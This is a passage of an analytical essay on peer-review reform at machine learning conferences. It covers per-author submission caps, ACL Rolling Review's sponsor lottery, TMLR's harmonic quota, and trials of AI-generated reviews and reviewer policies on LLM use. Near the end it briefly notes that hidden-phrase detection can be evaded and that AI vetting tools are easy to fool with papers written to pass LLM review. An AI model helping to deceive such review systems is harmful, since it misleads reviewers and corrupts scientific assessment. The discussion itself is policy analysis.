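The limit also has no effect on a large group led by one experienced person. In the earlier example of a professor with six submissions, all six papers would count as having a qualified author even if no one else in the group qualified. ICML's mandate had a similar weakness.

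Based on figures ICLR published, the newcomer limit would have removed fewer than 8% of its 2026 submissions. About 40% of the submissions without a reviewer, or 8% of all submissions, had an author who had submitted more than one such paper, and each author could still have submitted one under the limit. If those papers had come in pairs, with the same authors on both, the limit would have removed about 4% of all submissions. ICLR expected papers without a reviewer to make up a much larger share in 2027. If that happens, the limit could remove more.

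In 2026, ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of the papers that had no author among its reviewers and chairs, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. Given ICLR's overall acceptance rate, this implies that it accepted roughly 460 papers from this group. Having no such author is therefore a useful sign of a weak paper, but refusing all these papers would have excluded several hundred good ones. ICLR's rule instead lets each newcomer choose which paper to submit.

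### What the 20-paper cap is for

Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors had more than 20 submissions in 2026. If ICLR had as many authors per submission as ICML, that was at most about 120 people. If they averaged 25 papers each, the cap would have removed up to 600 papers, or 3% of the total. The reduction would probably have been smaller, because some of these authors wrote papers together and a group could remove an author from a paper instead of withdrawing it.

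ICLR also wanted the cap to stop people from flooding the conference with poor papers and to protect the newcomer limit. A qualified researcher could otherwise get around that limit by becoming a co-author on any number of newcomers' papers. With the cap, one person can do this for no more than 20 papers.

The organisers find it hard to imagine one person contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, and write that they could have defended a much lower cap. They set the cap at 20 because junior researchers cannot always control how many papers their supervisor joins, and a tighter cap at short notice might have hurt them. No author had more than 20 papers accepted in 2026, and many of those who submitted more than 20 had acceptance rates well below average.

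A lower cap would save more reviewing, but it would also lead to more rejections that have nothing to do with quality. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) examines how to minimise these, using 11 years of ICLR submissions. Suppose the cap is 25 and two professors have 26 papers each, including one they wrote together. The organisers could reject a different paper for each professor, but rejecting the joint paper would bring both within the limit with one rejection instead of two. Choosing rejections this way across a whole conference avoided up to 19% of unnecessary desk rejections. However, this method chooses papers by their author lists, so the one it rejects may be the best.

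ACL Rolling Review added a cap of five papers as first author, including shared first authorship. The cap will affect very few people if submission habits resemble those at ICLR 2025, where hardly anyone had that many first-author papers. It is probably aimed at people who generate papers in bulk under their own names.

### ACL Rolling Review's sponsors and lottery

ICLR and CVPR limit how many papers each author can submit, so the total can still grow with the number of authors. ACL Rolling Review instead limits how many papers it reviews.

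ACL Rolling Review requires each submission to name a qualified "service contributor", who will work as a reviewer or chair and need not be an author. One person can serve for at most two submissions per cycle, or at most ten reviews. If authors name the same person on more than two papers, ACL Rolling Review randomly chooses which ones that person covers. The contributor must register within 48 hours of the submission deadline and vouch that the paper is ready for consideration at a top conference.

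A paper goes into a lottery for any remaining reviewing capacity if its authors name no contributor or if their contributor fails to register in time. ACL Rolling Review desk-rejects the papers that lose. These rules applied from the October 2026 deadline for two language-processing conferences, NAACL and COLING, although ACL Rolling Review was still working out the details when it announced them.

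The size of the lottery depends on how hard contributors work. Let s be the share of submissions with a contributor, c the number of reviews contributed per supported submission, and r the number of reviews each paper needs. After the supported papers have their reviews, a paper without a contributor has a chance of getting in of

s × (c/r − 1) / (1 − s)

or 100% if this comes to more than 1. Suppose that 62% of submissions have a contributor, as in May 2026, that each contributor covers two papers, and that each paper needs three reviews:

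| Reviews written by each contributor | Chance in the lottery |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0% |
| 7 | 27% |
| 8 | 54% |
| 9 | 82% |
| 10 | 100% |

The table shows that newcomers' access conflicts with reviewers' workload. Newcomers without a sponsor have almost no chance if contributors write only enough reviews for the papers they support. For every newcomer to get in, contributors would each have to write ten reviews, which is nearly twice the average at ICML 2026 and which ACL Rolling Review calls "a relatively high service load". The table leaves out volunteers who have no submission, who would improve the odds, and contributors who serve as chairs and write no reviews, who would worsen them.

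The policy therefore stops reviewers' workload from growing without limit, but it doesn't guarantee a light load. To reduce overload, the organisers would have to set the number of reviews per contributor well below ten and accept that more papers would lose the lottery.

ACL Rolling Review's policy is also stricter than ICML's for groups with few experienced members. If the professor in the earlier example were the only qualified author on six papers, ICML would exempt four of them. Under ACL Rolling Review's policy, those four would need outside contributors or luck.

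### A quota that depends on the number of co-authors

A fixed cap counts each paper as one full submission for every author, whether it has one author or thirty. Shah objects that each member of a large team is responsible for only part of the demand for reviews. When a senior researcher reaches the cap, junior co-authors may be unable to submit their joint work, even if they have submitted very little themselves.

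Counting a paper with *a* authors as 1/*a* of a paper against each author's budget has the opposite fault. Someone with a budget of two could submit only two papers alone, but could submit ten by adding four names to each.

Shah's formula sets a cost between the two. It starts from a model of how much credit each author receives for a paper. Let

H_a = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a

The lead author of a paper with *a* authors receives 1/H_a of the credit, where H_a = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*a*. The second author receives half as much as the lead author, the third author a third as much, and so on. With five authors, H_a is about 2.28, so the lead author receives 44% of the credit. Surveys of researchers in several fields support this model.

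If each paper costs its authors f(a), a lead author with a budget of k can submit k/f(a) papers and earn total credit of

k / (f(a) × H_a)

A solo paper counts as 1 toward the limit and earns all the credit, so an author working alone can earn k. Adding names cannot raise the total above k as long as f(a) is at least 1/H_a. A lower value would let teams submit more papers but would make it worthwhile to pad author lists. Shah therefore sets the shared part of a paper's count at exactly 1/H_a.

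Shah then adds a fixed part that each author pays however many co-authors there are, because every listed author benefits from the submission and adds to the queue. After rescaling so that a solo paper still costs 1, the Harmonic Quota Rule is

f(a) = N₁/N∞ + (1 − N₁/N∞) / H_a

N₁ is each author's budget and also the number of papers they could submit alone. N∞ is the most papers any author can submit, however many co-authors they have. Authors can submit a paper only if each of them has enough budget left.

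In Shah's example, N₁ is 2 and N∞ is 20. A five-author paper counts as 0.1 + 0.9/2.28, or about 0.49, against each author's budget of 2. An author who always works in teams of five can therefore submit four papers, which total 1.98.

Shah's generalised rule lets organisers choose how many papers an author may submit in teams of a realistic size, since they may find it hard to choose a value for a team of infinite size. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* adopt this version, allowing two papers a year for someone who works alone and nine for someone who always works in teams of nine.

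Those numbers are too generous for the original formula. Going from two papers to nine multiplies the allowance by 4.5, but H₉ is only 2.83. In such cases the generalised rule replaces H_a with

H_a,p = 1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + … + 1/a^p

and chooses p so that the total for the chosen team size comes out right. For TMLR, p is about 0.54, and a paper with a authors costs each of them 1/H_a,p. A five-author paper costs about 0.32.

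The next table compares the number of whole papers an author could submit in a year, if all of them had the same number of authors:

| Authors per paper | Cost split equally | Shah's example of the harmonic rule | TMLR | TMLR, for reviewers and editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | 18 | 4 | 9 | 18 |

A professor who does not review for TMLR and submits six papers in a year, each with four students, uses 1.91 of a budget of 2. That leaves 0.09, which is too little for a seventh paper, even one with nine authors, which would use 0.22. A student who appeared on only one of the six still has 1.68 left, but cannot submit another paper with the professor until the next year. So the rule reduces the problem of senior authors blocking junior ones but does not remove it.

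TMLR also counts desk-rejected papers toward authors' submission limits, which should encourage authors to send their best work. Authors' rankings of their own papers at ICML 2023 suggest that they have some idea which work that is, although Shah notes that co-authors may disagree.

Shah acknowledges that under TMLR's choice of numbers, with p below 1, authors can gain credit by padding the author list. In the model of credit, a lead author with nine papers and eight co-authors on each receives credit equivalent to 3.2 solo papers, compared with two for working alone. Under the stricter harmonic rule, that author would receive less than two. TMLR accepted a greater risk of padding to leave more room for real collaboration.

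The risk may be small. Each paper also takes 0.22 from the yearly quota of each of the eight added authors, so nine such papers would use it up. Colleagues who publish in TMLR would therefore be reluctant to be added, but people who never submit there would lose nothing. TMLR threatens lifetime bans for attempts to get round the quota, for example by opening duplicate accounts. Its authorship rules also require every author to have contributed substantially and to take responsibility for the whole paper.

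Two researchers also gain nothing by adding each other to their papers. If each has written one solo paper, the two papers use up a combined 2 units under TMLR's rule, compared with 2.37 if both names are on both papers.

### ICLR's 60,000 submissions

Submissions to ICLR roughly tripled in a year despite its new limits. Hiemstra (2026), a computer scientist, wrote on 8 October that ICLR 2027 had received 60,000 submissions, and shared a post in which Denny Zhou said this was more than all previous years combined. Zhou's table includes the figure 55,972, which must be the total for 2013 to 2026, since ICLR 2026 had only 19,525 submissions.

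There might have been even more submissions without the limits. But a limit per author can do little when the number of authors is rising quickly. If every newcomer submits the one paper the rule allows, ICLR can receive tens of thousands of papers without anyone breaking the rule.

At the 2026 rate of 3.9 reviews per paper, 60,000 submissions would need about 234,000 reviews. The 18,054 people who reviewed for ICLR 2026 would have to write 13 each. To keep the average at 4.2 reviews per person, ICLR would need about 55,000 reviewers. Early desk rejections could reduce these numbers considerably, but the organisers would still need far more reviewers than the year before.

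The increase could spread to ICML. If ICLR accepts the same proportion of papers as in 2026, it will reject about 44,000. If a quarter of those went to ICML 2027, that would add 11,000 submissions, nearly half of ICML's total for 2026. Whether so many could reach ICML in time depends on when ICLR announces its decisions.

Preprint servers, where researchers post papers without peer review, have the same problem. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the largest in this field, roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October 2026, arXiv temporarily limited how fast anyone can submit while it improves its moderation. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that a person used to be able to write papers only so quickly, and that AI tools have made that limit uncertain.

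Boboris also reports a sharp rise in submissions per author at open repositories. ICML's figures up to 2026 suggested that the growth in submissions came from newcomers instead. arXiv's September figures are more recent, but they cover many fields. If submissions per author are now rising in machine learning too, caps on individual authors will matter more than ICLR's 2026 figures suggest.

Hiemstra would replace open submission with conferences of invited speakers only, which he thinks would allow better representation of women and of researchers from low-income countries. This would remove the need for mass reviewing. But organisers would have to know whom to invite, and researchers they didn't know could no longer bring their work to notice by submitting a paper.

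### The objection that the rules shut out newcomers

ICLR concedes that its limits will hurt some good researchers. An established scientist from another discipline may count as a newcomer because they published at venues outside the list. A student may have several strong papers to resubmit after poor reviews elsewhere, but no qualified co-author. The organisers argue that keeping the old system would burden nearly everyone more, including first-time authors, whose papers would also receive worse reviews.

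That argument is stronger for ICLR and CVPR, where a newcomer can always submit one paper, than for ACL Rolling Review, where a newcomer without a sponsor may get no review. When asked why it did not allow each newcomer one free submission, ACL Rolling Review said the data showed this would not work. There, 38% of submissions came without a reviewer, and most of their authors had submitted only one paper. A rule like ICLR's would therefore have removed few of these submissions, though it could be moderately useful at another venue.

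ACL Rolling Review has also made it easier for newcomers to qualify as reviewers. It broadened its reviewer qualifications in August 2026 and later added more qualifying venues. People with a strong record of reviewing but too few publications can apply for manual approval. It has also proposed matching newcomers with mentors and letting experienced secondary reviewers, who help others with their reviews, become fully qualified.

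These measures would help people on the edge of qualifying, but would do less for first-time authors, who have no publications or reviewing record and would need time to acquire either. Their quickest route is an outside sponsor. A student at a large laboratory can probably find one among colleagues, but a researcher at a university with no language-processing group may know nobody to ask. ACL Rolling Review suggests that authors "leverage their networks", but isolated newcomers lack such networks. The lottery at least treats them equally.

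Outside sponsors do solve the problem of "gift authorships", which the other schemes encourage. ICLR acknowledges that qualified researchers now have an incentive to offer to put their names on papers they did not work on. The organisers are watching for such deals and have asked people to report them. ACL Rolling Review's policy lets a newcomer get a qualified person's help without falsely listing that person as an author.

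However, the sponsor gets little in return for up to five reviews per paper and takes on some risk, because ACL Rolling Review may penalise or ban people who repeatedly endorse poor work. Friends and supervisors may still agree to sponsor a paper, but strangers would have less reason to unless authors paid them. Paid endorsements would favour well-funded newcomers.

All these rules use an author's record as a proxy for whether the paper deserves a review. TMLR plans a more direct test. In September 2026, it published Shah's account of inviting authors to discuss ten submissions headed for desk rejection. Most authors could not answer basic or technical questions about their work. The ten papers were chosen because they already looked bad, so they cannot show how common the problem is, but they do show that some people submit papers they do not understand.

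From January 2027, TMLR will ask some authors to take an interview before their papers go to full review. An automated system called greCAPTCHA will conduct the interviews, and its designers tested the questions on people in an experiment, according to TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). An author without publications or connections could pass by knowing the paper well. An interview would not catch a weak paper whose authors understand it, and authors who struggle to answer questions in English might do worse than they deserve.

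TMLR will also expect projects to be much more ambitious than a year or two ago, because AI has made research faster. It will ask all authors to explain how each paper fits their broader research plans, which it hopes will turn attention away from producing individual papers. The explanations become public when TMLR reveals the authors' names. ICLR puts similar pressure on authors by naming them at the end of reviewing, even if their paper is rejected. This may deter people with a reputation to protect from submitting bad papers, but it puts less pressure on newcomers who don't have one yet.

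### More compulsion, with one exception

Three of the four schemes responded to growth in submissions by making reviewing more compulsory. ICML exempted a paper from the reviewing requirement if none of its authors was qualified to review. ICLR and CVPR now allow each author only one such paper, and ACL Rolling Review does not guarantee such papers a review.

ACL Rolling Review also made the penalty for failing to review harsher. A contributor who has an emergency must report it and find a suitable replacement, or ACL Rolling Review will desk-reject every paper they serve for or co-authored. ICML's written rule was about as severe, though the program chairs applied it more narrowly in March 2026.

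Turning papers away when reviewers run out could reduce or increase AI use, depending on why reviewers rely on it. If the main cause is overload, the limit should reduce AI use, provided the organisers keep the number of reviews per person low. If the main cause is reluctance to review, the limit could increase it, because more of the reviewers would be taking part only to protect a paper.

Outside contributors might behave differently from authors who have to review because they submitted papers. They agreed to help, so they may be more willing. But those who agreed as a favour to a student or friend may be busy and have little interest in the papers they are assigned. ACL Rolling Review could compare the two groups, since it will know which contributors also wrote the papers they support.

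TMLR is the exception because it doesn't require authors to review. Instead, it doubles the annual submission quota of those who serve as reviewers or as action editors, who do much the same job as area chairs. Someone who wants to publish only a few papers can decline to review without penalty. This is close to Zhong's idea of giving credit for reviewing, with extra submissions as the reward.

This reward's weakness is that using it creates more reviewing work. Suppose five colleagues always publish together. They can submit six papers a year if none of them reviews, and 12 if all five do. At TMLR's minimum of three reviews per paper, the six extra papers need at least 18 more reviews, so each colleague must write an average of 3.6 reviews just to cover them. TMLR gains if most reviewers leave part of their larger quota unused, as many probably will, but the people who value the reward most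 are those who want to submit the most papers.

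## New rules and trials for AI in reviewing

Some conferences have officially brought AI into reviewing, either as an extra reviewer or as a tool for human reviewers. Others have changed their rules on how reviewers may use LLMs on their own, which submission limits don't address. If workload drives AI use, the most important reforms are those that reduce reviewers' work, but few of these changes are designed to do that. No venue appears to have published a measured saving in reviewers' time.

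### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

In autumn 2025, AAAI-26 gave each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review, in addition to at least two human reviews. No major conference had done this before, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026).

LLMs tend to write poor reviews when given a single prompt, so the organisers split the job into stages. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The whole run took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper, or less than $23,000 in total. OpenAI donated credits to cover the cost.

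The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers. The pilot added a check and probably some work, although AAAI (2025) had announced it as a way to improve efficiency. Everyone involved had one more review to read, and many found it too long. Senior committee members also had to look through the AI reviews for biased or inappropriate content, according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025).

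To save work, a conference would have to replace a human review with the AI one. If ICML had done that for every main-track paper in 2026, the average load would have fallen from 5.2 reviews to 3.9. The AI reviews would have cost about $24,000 at AAAI's price. Each paper would have had only 2.8 human reviews on average, so the AI review would have needed to be good.

The people who received AAAI's reviews mostly thought they were. Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses, each rating one type of review on a scale from −2 to 2. The table gives eight of the nine criteria, with positive numbers where AI reviews did better:

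| Criterion | Difference between AI and human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Overall thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors in the review itself | −0.22 |
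| Keeping minor issues in proportion | −0.38 |

These differences may make the AI reviews look better than they are. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, so the overall averages compare different mixes of people. Authors may also resent human reviewers who have just given their papers low scores, whereas the AI gave no scores. The differences were indeed smaller among committee members than among authors. Authors also gave only 575 responses about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers.

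Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI review had raised concerns that a human would have struggled to find, and 49.4% said it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper, but it is hard to know whether that is low without the same figure for human reviews. These results support using AI alongside human reviewers more than replacing them.

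### How accurate AI reviews are

Ratings show what people thought of a review but not whether it was right, so Biswas and colleagues had an LLM plant errors in papers from the previous year's conference and checked how many the system found. The system caught 63.9% of the 783 errors, compared with 42.9% for an LLM given a single prompt. It did best on errors of correctness (76.4%) and worst on errors of significance (44.8%). The stage dedicated to significance had caught 53.2% of the significance errors, but the final review omitted some of them.

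This test is limited because an LLM also judged whether each review had caught the error, and because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. It also counted only errors found, not false accusations, which matter just as much to a reviewer who has to check them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) gives some idea of how common false accusations are. Its checker, built on GPT-5, looked for objective mistakes in published machine learning papers. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 83.2%, so about 53 were false alarms. An area chair would need to check such a report before rejecting a paper because of it, but checking one specific claim is much quicker than searching a whole paper for mistakes.

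Human reviewers don't set a very high standard for finding flaws. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

AI reviewers seem weaker at following an argument. Dycke and Gurevych (2026) reach the conclusion in their title, *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. This is hard to reconcile with a detection rate of 76% for errors of correctness, though the systems and the faults were different. An LLM may be better at noticing a wrong equation than a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results. The written comments at AAAI are consistent with this, since the most common complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance. Most of this evidence comes from models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

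AI reviews may be more consistent than human ones in some respects. At AAAI, authors' ratings of thoroughness varied less for AI reviews than for human reviews. This suggests that the AI reviews were similarly thorough from paper to paper, but it doesn't show that the system would make the same criticisms if it reviewed a paper twice. A system can also be consistently unfair. *Justice in Judgment* (Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) varied the author details given to LLMs and found that the reviews favoured authors from highly ranked institutions. AAAI's system received only the anonymous PDF, which should remove most of this bias, unless a web search turned up a version with names on it.

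### AI reviews at AISTATS, EMNLP and TMLR

The trials since AAAI-26 differ mainly in who sees the AI review and when. AISTATS 2027 is producing an AI review of every submission, limited to factual correctness. Its *Call for Papers* gave human reviewers from 15 October to 5 November 2026 to write their own reviews without seeing the AI review. Authors were to receive both the human and AI reviews on 16 November, and reviewers and area chairs could use the AI review in the discussion afterwards.

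Hiding the AI review protects the reviewers' independence, because they can't copy it and it can't influence their first impression. It also prevents the AI review from saving them time on their own reviews. AISTATS still expects at least three full reviews of each paper. It tries to reduce the load more directly by capping submissions at 12 per author, or three for authors who have never had a paper accepted at AISTATS, ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS.

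According to Kim and colleagues, EMNLP 2026 went further and planned to hide reviews from several AI systems from its reviewers. Only authors would see them, after replying to their human reviewers. The AI reviews therefore don't reduce reviewers' workload or provide a check on the decision. They are meant for research, and University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026) describes a survey that compares how useful and factually accurate the systems' reviews are. EMNLP does not seem to have published results yet.

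TMLR has the greatest need for relief. It used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19 days, according to the statistics blog post *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026). Kim and colleagues report that TMLR tested several AI reviewers on assessing a paper's soundness and is now deploying one. The AI reviewer adds a check, but it would save work only if human reviewers trusted it enough to spend less time on proofs and experiments themselves, and nobody has reported whether they do.

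Outside machine learning, the information systems conference ECIS will add an AI review in 2027 but let authors refuse it. According to its *FAQ*, papers will get two human reviews either way, so here too the AI review does not replace a human reviewer.

Before the 2026 submission deadline, ICML let authors get feedback on their drafts from a Google AI tool, as Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues describe in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*. Reviewers never saw the feedback. The tool could reduce the reviewing load, because better drafts should be easier to review and an author who learns of a fatal error may decide not to submit. But it could also increase the load by making weak papers look ready.

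### AI help for the reviewer

Other trials give the AI to the reviewer. In a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, described by Kim and colleagues, an AI tool commented on reviews that people had already written. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% did the extra work of revising their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who did not know which version was which found them more informative.

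ACL Rolling Review has offered something similar since March 2026. Its tool, REVAS, checks the weaknesses section of a draft review and flags comments that are vague, unsupported or unhelpful. From May it also flagged some common lazy criticisms, such as that a method is too simple or a topic too niche. It has no access to the paper and suggests no content. *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026) reports that the tool flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews and that the reviews improved after editing. However, the tool itself measured the improvement, so reviewers may simply have learned to satisfy it. The organisers also plan to check whether authors complain less about their reviews, which would be a better test.

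NeurIPS 2026 is running the experiment most likely to show how AI help affects reviewers. It randomly assigns each paper in a participating reviewer's batch to one of three conditions. In the first, the reviewer works without AI help. In the other two, the reviewer can use an LLM inside the reviewing website, with little guidance in the second condition and more structured guidance in the third. NeurIPS logs all messages between the reviewer and the LLM. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them.

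Each person reviews different papers under different conditions, so a naturally quick or careful reviewer can't distort the comparison. At ICML, by contrast, each reviewer followed one AI policy throughout. The logs should also show what reviewers ask the AI to do, which surveys and classifiers can only suggest. But reviewers and authors had to consent, so reluctant reviewers are probably rare in the sample. A reviewer in the unaided condition might also open a chatbot in another window, which would make AI help look less effective than it is.

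NeurIPS does not appear to have published results yet. In its plan, it mentions effects on the review and the kinds of interaction, but not time spent. It would be a pity not to measure time, since about three-quarters of the LLM users in ICML's July survey said that AI saved them time and nobody has checked whether it did. Even a real saving might not last. If AI cut the time per review by a fifth, five papers would take as long as four do now, and an organiser short of reviewers would be tempted to assign a sixth.

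| Trial | Effect on reviewers' work | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI-26 | Adds a check and another review to read | Favourable ratings; 63.9% of planted errors found |
| AISTATS 2027 | Adds a check during discussion | None |
| EMNLP 2026 | None, since only authors see the AI reviews | None |
| TMLR | Adds a check on soundness | No effect on load reported |
| ICLR 2025 | Adds a check on the review | 27% of reviewers revised; reviews more informative |
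| REVAS | Adds an optional check on the review | Improvement by the tool's own measure |
| NeurIPS 2026 | May save time on each review | None |

### Whether to ban, disclose or supply

Organisers also have to decide how to handle reviewers' own use of AI. They can ban it and try to catch offenders, permit it and require disclosure, or supply an approved tool.

Bans remain common. Kim and colleagues list AISTATS, CVPR and ECCV among the conferences that prohibited reviewers from using LLMs in 2026. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, told reviewers not to write reviews with LLMs, because peer review is a dialogue between reviewers and authors, but it tolerated AI tools for checking the language (FAccT, 2026). Its instructions to area chairs also forbade uploading submissions, or even fragments of them, to third-party websites (FAccT, 2025). A ban is simple to state,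 but it saves reviewers no work, and ICML's experience suggests that organisers will catch only a small share of those who break it.

Some conferences require reviewers to disclose their AI use. The quantum information conference QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing* lets reviewers use AI if they report how and how much they used it, and verify any AI analysis they rely on. ICLR's stricter *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who generates or edits part of a review with an LLM to also submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the LLM. Chairs may read the original assessment, but authors don't see it.

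Reviewers who follow this rule do more work than those who don't use an LLM, and ICLR suggests submitting the original text instead. The rule should still help people who struggle with written English, since they can polish a review without hiding it. It also makes detection easier, because the original assessment is supposed to be purely human and a classifier only has to distinguish human text from AI text, which it does well. ICLR treats an AI-written original, or one that differs substantially from the final review, as misrepresentation. The rule's weakness is that reviewers can avoid submitting an original by not disclosing their LLM use.

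An approved tool can protect confidentiality and keep a record. ACL Rolling Review's REVAS, for example, runs entirely on a university's own computers and shares no data with commercial providers. A conference could also build a tool that blocks forbidden tasks, such as listing a paper's weaknesses, so that reviewers wouldn't have to interpret a policy line by line. But as Kim and colleagues point out, reviewers could still use ChatGPT instead. An approved tool is probably the best option for reviewers who want to follow the rules but find them confusing, though it does little about those who don't care.

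### What ICML's reviewers and area chairs wanted

Many respondents to ICML's July survey doubted that any rule could work. Some praised the hidden-phrase test but called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around it. They wanted conferences to judge the reviews themselves and punish bad ones however they were written. Others asked for an LLM hosted by the conference, with its use logged.

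Still, few respondents said that knowing people would break the rules would change their preferred policy. Of the 723 who wrote about this, 43.6% said their preference would stay the same, 4.0% said it would change, and the rest described a policy without saying whether it was a change. Among those who changed their minds, some moved to a total ban because they saw any permitted use as a "slippery slope", while others moved to broad permission because they thought unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

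The table breaks down the 1,457 answers on whether ICML should pilot labelled AI reviews alongside human ones:

| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot them for authors who opt in | 462 | 31.7% |
| Pilot them for all submissions | 324 | 22.2% |
| Do not use them | 436 | 29.9% |
| Unsure | 235 | 16.1% |

A majority backed some kind of pilot, but fewer than a quarter backed the kind AAAI ran and AISTATS planned, in which every paper gets an AI review. ECIS's opt-out falls between the two options. The question didn't cover replacing human reviews with AI ones, the version that would reduce workload, and support for that would presumably be lower.

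### Uniformity, confidentiality and papers written for machines

Some of the objections are matters of principle that better accuracy would not address. Among those who had not used LLMs and explained why, 11.8% of reviewers and 22.0% of area chairs said that people should do the reviewing regardless of what the technology can do.

Respondents also worried that AI would make judgments more uniform. If four reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing a flaw and work independently, all four miss it about 6% of the time. If they all rely on the same LLM, which also has a 50% chance, they miss it half the time. But adding one AI review to four independent human reviews would reduce the risk to about 3%, provided the AI's mistakes were unrelated to the reviewers'. The danger comes mainly from reviewers privately consulting the same few models. An official AI review avoids much of this danger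 if reviewers can't see it until they have finished their own, as at AISTATS.

Confidentiality is a fair concern when reviewers paste papers into whatever chatbot they have. Official systems can protect it better. AAAI's answer was that its system saw only anonymous papers, but this is incomplete because anonymity doesn't protect unpublished ideas. Authors also need to know who runs the model and what happens to the data.

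The hardest objection to answer is that authors will write their papers to suit AI reviewers. One ICML respondent foresaw LLMs writing papers "that pass LLM reviews", and some AAAI respondents had the same fear. The tools are also vulnerable to deliberate deception, as the title of Ananya's *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (2026) indicates. But authors can distort their work without deceiving anyone. Jessica argues that any automated check that directs reviewers' attention will change what researchers do, because they will put effort into whatever it rewards and neglect other things, such as better theory or exploratory work.

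Jessica separates checks for basic integrity, such as fake citations or missing code, from checks that stand in for scientific quality, such as statistical significance or robustness. Authors who adapt to the first kind mostly make their papers more honest, while those who adapt to the second may only make their papers look rigorous. Given the number of submissions, Jessica doesn't conclude that conferences should avoid AI. On this view, AISTATS's review of factual correctness is a safer start than AAAI's stage on significance, where AAAI's system also found the fewest planted errors.
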